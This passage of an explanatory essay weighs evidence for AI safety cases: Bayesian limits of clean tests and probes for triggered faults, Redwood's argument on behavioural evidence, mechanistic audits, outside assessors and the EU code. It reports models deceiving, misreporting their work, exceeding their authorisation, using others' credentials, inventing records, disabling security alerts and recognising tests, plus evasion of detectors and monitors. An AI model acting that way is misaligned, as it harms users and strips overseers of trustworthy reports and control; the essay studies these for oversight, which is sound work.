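| The effect of a change | The same tasks run with and without the change | Nothing else differs between the two sets of runs | An irrelevant change works just as well |
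| The cause of one event | Logs and reruns with one step altered, plus internal interventions if the claim is about what the model represented | The reruns recreate the original conditions | Unaltered reruns never produce the event, or the model treats them as a simulation |

OpenAI met one of these signs in 2026, when limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The earlier evaluations may have been accurate for the tasks they contained, but they did not support a claim about much longer ones.

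Evidence can also go out of date. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version. The mechanism behind a behaviour may change while the test scores stay the same. Developers should therefore state which version of the model a safety case covers, and after an update they have to show which parts of the argument still hold.

### What a clean result is worth

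Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should move the person who has to decide. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model misbehaves only under a certain trigger, which appears in one test in a million. The developer runs 10,000 tests and all are clean. A sound model would always produce this result, and a faulty one would produce it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The chance that the model is faulty is now

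(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4.95%

The tests have told the developer almost nothing about this fault, as the bounds on black-box testing would lead one to expect.

The developer then applies a probe that flags 90% of models with such faults and 1% of sound models. If it doesn't flag this model, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.0495 × 0.10) / (0.0495 × 0.10 + 0.9505 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

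Achieving the same reduction would take about 2.3 million more clean tests. If the probe catches only half of the faulty models, a clean result leaves the chance that the model is faulty at about 2.6%, which 680,000 more clean tests would also achieve.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the 90% figure. Suppose it comes from a trial in which the probe flagged 18 of 20 models with known faults. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%, so the chance of a fault after a clean result could be anywhere from under 0.1% to 1.6%.

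The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the 20 models were the wrong ones to test. In nearly all the models available for testing a probe, researchers planted the faults, and a fault that arose by accident may look different inside the network. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the probe detects 90% of accidental faults too and that it flags models with such faults no more often than sound ones. The average detection rate is then 45.5%, and a clean result leaves a 2.8% chance of a fault. Testing the probe on another thousand planted faults would not lower that figure much, because it would not show whether the results carry over to accidental ones.

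The calculation needs the share of faulty models that a probe would flag on ordinary inputs alone, but published probe scores often measure something else. The scores for the sleeper-agent probes, for example, measure how well the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Internal evidence is only as reliable as its validation, which is largely behavioural because researchers know the test models are faulty from having seen them misbehave.

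An alarm would be harder to act on than a clean result. If the 90% probe flags the model, the chance of a fault rises from 4.95% to about 82%. Most people would not want to release a model with those odds. But the model would still have about an 18% chance of being sound, and the developer would have to tell colleagues, investors and perhaps a regulator that it must scrap an expensive model that nobody has seen do anything wrong.

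### Evidence that persuades people

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that people will take strong and expensive action against a model only if they can see and understand something bad that it did.

The essay imagines a tool trained to report honestly what a model knows. The tool predicts that an action the model proposes would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that such a tool would have excellent support from theory and experiment, but expects that even then its prediction would not trigger a strong response. Redwood expects the same for a deception probe that becomes more active when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape. If Redwood is right,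 a misaligned AI whose harmful actions are too subtle for people to understand could carry them out without leaving evidence that would persuade the people in charge.

Redwood still sees several uses for internal methods. They can help researchers find an input on which the model does something visibly terrible, although someone who searches hard enough may be able to make any model look bad. They can also support one interpretation of observed misconduct, for example that an AI sabotaged research on purpose. Staff who trust a detector can tighten their controls without convincing anyone else, and a company could commit in advance to acting if the detector raises an alarm.

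One reader replied that interpretability researchers should treat the essay as a challenge to communicate better. That may help, but a track record probably matters more. Patients agree to surgery based on scans that few of them can read, because doctors have compared many earlier scans with what surgeons found. People could come to trust a probe in a similar way if models it flagged later misbehaved. Redwood more or less accepts this, allowing that internal evidence could be enough when behaviour supports it fairly directly.

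Redwood suggested that researchers could use a sufficiently robust detector to develop treatments for misalignment, repeatedly changing a model until the detector no longer flags it. Another reader objected that the model might instead become misaligned in a way the detector misses. This is a serious risk. Such training would also make the calculation above unreliable, because a detection rate measured beforehand is weak evidence of how well the detector works on the changed model.

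Redwood's argument also depends on who has the burden of proof. It is convincing if critics have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone will withdraw it. But if a developer has to show that a model is safe before releasing it, an unexplained alarm leaves the safety case incomplete. Delaying a release is also less disruptive than withdrawing a model that millions of people use, so weaker evidence can justify a delay.

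OpenAI's monitoring divides the work in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that screen a model's activations and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

### The case for mechanistic audits

Other researchers think regulators and auditors should demand more than behavioural evidence, regardless of what people find persuasive. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* starts from medical, legal and financial uses, where regulators want verifiable guarantees that behavioural testing alone cannot provide. It sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals. For instance, experts in the field of use must define the safety property, and technical auditors must find the circuits that matter and confirm their role. The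 auditors must translate the explanation into terms those experts understand and estimate how much of the behaviour it covers. If someone corrects a fault, they must verify that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

Current methods fail two of the requirements. Nobody can yet automatically locate the relevant circuits in large models, or translate them faithfully into another field's concepts with measured coverage. An auditor therefore can't audit a frontier model at all, and without a measure of coverage couldn't tell a regulator how much an audit had left out. For now, the paper is a better argument for funding research than for making mechanistic audits compulsory.

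Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to design models for inspection from the start. They propose tamper-proof logs that trace decisions to circuits, and standard interventions that certification bodies could repeat on every version of a model to check that its circuits still behave the same way. Insurers could examine the circuits that matter for safety and set prices accordingly.

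The case for mechanistic evidence is weakest in insurance, because an insurer can set a premium from a stable failure rate alone. It is stronger for certifying a new version, which has no track record. But the certifier can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their behaviour, so it needs to understand the model's circuits mainly for claims that go beyond those tasks.

Sengupta and colleagues also warn that their own approach can produce "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a network's internals fails under scrutiny but gives false confidence to an auditor who accepts it. They rate mechanistic interpretability as more scalable than red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but acknowledge that activation patching doesn't yet scale to frontier models. Red-teamers already test those models routinely.

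### How OpenAI decided against GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, a month before the planned launch, on the model's behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

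OpenAI did not need a mechanistic explanation to make this decision. If a model misreports its actions too often in tests, the developer has enough reason to hold it back, whether the cause is a hidden goal or a careless habit. The right repair, however, may depend on the cause. A good result in the same tests would not have been enough to justify release, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

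In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described the evidence behind the company's decisions: fixed tests for known problems, observations from training and real use, and auditing by AI agents that keep changing the task until the model misbehaves. Each makes up for a weakness in another. Fixed tests allow clean comparisons between models but cover only failures someone has thought of. Real use reveals unexpected failures, such as an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The auditing agents look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too serious to wait for. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI doesn't list interpretability as a separate source of evidence, though it mentions controlled experiments.

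OpenAI found that some models that often reason about what a test is looking for, which it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that such models will behave better in tests than in use. A developer who scaled up the measured failure rate for that reason would have adjusted it in the wrong direction. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for choosing between models even where their rates were wrong.

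The evidence a developer needs also depends on what other safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the argument for its safety has to rest more on how the model itself behaves. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI's training guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting a threshold that blocks further progress.

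### What outside assessors can see

Most of the evidence in these decisions is private, so outsiders can check a safety case only if the developer gives them access to it. Anthropic gave METR what it calls employee-like access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about its systems. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

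Even METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. It would be hard to check a detailed claim about a model's mechanism without knowing how the model is built, so METR is in a much better position to check behavioural claims.

Reviewers with good access can specify where they disagree with a developer instead of only judging its models safe or unsafe. METR used a private version and other unpublished data to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

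OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with restrictions on which staff it can question |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
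| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and although it plans to publish some findings, its main audience is inside OpenAI. The public will therefore learn more from these assessments about how OpenAI's models behave than about how they work.

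OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, many past transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and they will report what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected their conclusions. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

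Other critics focus on conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots, but that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published support much of the complaint.

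These limits affect how much weight to give an assessor's finding of no problems. As with a probe, readers need to know how likely the assessor was to find a problem if one existed. A six-week review of selected tests by people who depend on the company for access might miss a lot, and nobody has measured how much.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. The evidence it requires is mainly behavioural. Developers who sign the code agree to use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The code lists question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and simulations as examples. It also mentions model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Developers could use these to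 validate their detectors.

The code doesn't require anyone to explain a model's behaviour mechanistically. It calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include a model's activations and gradients where appropriate. This allows evaluators to use internal evidence, but the code doesn't specify how much weight that evidence should carry. It is sensible for the law to go no further for now, given the requirements that mechanistic audits still fail.

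OpenAI has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's frontier AI law. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models the company uses only internally, where the risk is that they get round human oversight.

Developers who sign the code must also explain in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the coding agent, one such condition would be a customer whose disks contain many junctions, but the company could include it only if someone there had thought of it.
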